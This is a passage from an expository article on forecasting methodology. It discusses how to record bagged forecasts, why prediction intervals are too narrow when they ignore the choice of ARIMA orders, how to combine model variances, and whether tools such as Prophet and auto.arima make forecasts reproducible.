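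Averaging forecasts adds to what must be recorded. Bagging uses random numbers, so others need the seed, the number of artificial series and the block length to reproduce a forecast exactly. It also means fitting 100 models instead of one, although Petropoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which the improvement levelled off after about 50. They suggest telling users which models went into the average and with what weights. This also shows how stable the choice of orders is. The choice is more stable if the program picks the same orders for 90 of the 100 series than if its most frequent pick accounts for only 25.

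### Intervals that ignore the choice of orders

The 95% interval in the sample record is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast error. It treats the orders as known, although the analyst chose them by looking at the data. In *Model uncertainty and forecast accuracy* (1996), Chatfield argues that choosing and fitting a model on the same data biases the coefficients and makes the intervals too narrow. In *Prediction Intervals* (1998), he adds that the error from estimating coefficients shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ and is usually small compared with the uncertainty about the model. In one of his examples, an ARIMA(1,1,0) and an AR(2) both fitted a series plausibly, but the ARIMA(1,1,0) gave much wider intervals. The wider intervals were more realistic, because the series rose sharply near the end and both models forecast it badly.

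A simulation by freerangestats.info isolates the effect of choosing the orders. It generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA(1,1,1) and forecast the last ten observations of each, once with the true orders and once with orders chosen by `auto.arima`. The 80% and 95% intervals contained the actual values only slightly less often than they should with the true orders, but noticeably less often with the chosen orders, for which the shortfall grew with the horizon. The published code sets no random seed for this experiment, so a rerun will not give identical figures, but with 10,000 series the standard error of a coverage rate near 95% is only about 0.2 percentage points.

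Real series also change in ways that no model predicts. Hyndman's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers, 2014) reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes.

A sensitivity table offers a rough correction. If each model has weight $w_i$, forecast $\hat y_i$ and error variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar y$ is the weighted average forecast, the variance of the combination of models is

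$$\sum_i w_i\left[\sigma_i^2+(\hat y_i-\bar y)^2\right]$$

The first term measures the uncertainty within each model, and the second measures the disagreement between models. For the fourth quarter of the invented series, with equal weights on all five models, the terms are 16.6 and 8.0. The 95% interval runs from 117.3 to 136.7, which is 60% wider than the recorded interval. It depends on which models are included, and without the seasonal naive forecast it runs from 120.1 to 136.3.

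The disagreement can be far larger. Chatfield describes Draper's study of ten econometric models of the oil price, fitted to data up to 1980. None of their intervals for 1990 contained the actual price. Draper estimated that the usual uncertainty about the future given the selected model made up only about 20% of the total variance. On that estimate, a realistic interval would have been about 2.2 times as wide.

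A cruder method, described in freerangestats.info's *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, takes the lowest and highest limits from all the models. In the invented example, this gives an interval of 112.4 to 138.9, more than twice as wide as the recorded one. Chatfield preferred to keep the ordinary formula for simplicity, but to use 80% or 90% intervals and tell users that these intervals assume the model is correctly identified and the future will be like the past.

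### Whether standardised tools solve the problem

When forecasts differ because analysts make different choices, one remedy is to give analysts fewer choices. Shapiro and Panvelwala make this case for Prophet, which automatically places the changes in trend and builds the seasonal pattern. They argue that forecasters should judge methods by reproducibility as well as accuracy, and that ARIMA does badly on reproducibility because its results vary with the specification.

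Two analysts who run the same version of Prophet or `auto.arima` on the same data with the same settings will get practically the same forecast, and they can document it in a few lines of code. This is useful to a firm with thousands of series and no time to study each one. Shapiro and Panvelwala compared four ARIMA specifications on the retail data with a single Prophet specification, so their experiment could show variation only in ARIMA. A fair test would also have varied Prophet's settings.

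Prophet has many settings to vary, and accepting a default is also a choice. By default, it allows up to 25 trend changes, all in the first 80% of the history, and another setting controls how large they can be. The user can also choose additive or multiplicative seasonality, a list of holidays and the width of the intervals.

Defaults can also lead every analyst to the same mistake. Everyone who ran AutoARIMA on Ebrahim and colleagues' two-year seasonal series would have left out the seasonality and done much worse than the seasonal naive forecast. Prophet similarly leaves out the yearly cycle by default when the history spans less than two years. When analysts choose by hand and disagree, readers can at least see that the data don't determine the choice. A shared default hides this uncertainty without reducing it.

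Even with a standard tool such as Prophet, someone has to choose the data version, the start date, how to treat outliers and whether to take logs before fitting the model. Shapiro and Panvelwala distinguish reproducibility of the data, of the computation and of the analysis, and concede that Prophet "does not inherently guarantee reproducibility". A Prophet forecast therefore needs the same kind of record as an ARIMA forecast. Its sensitivity table could include the seasonal naive forecast and Prophet forecasts made with two or three different limits on how much the trend can change.
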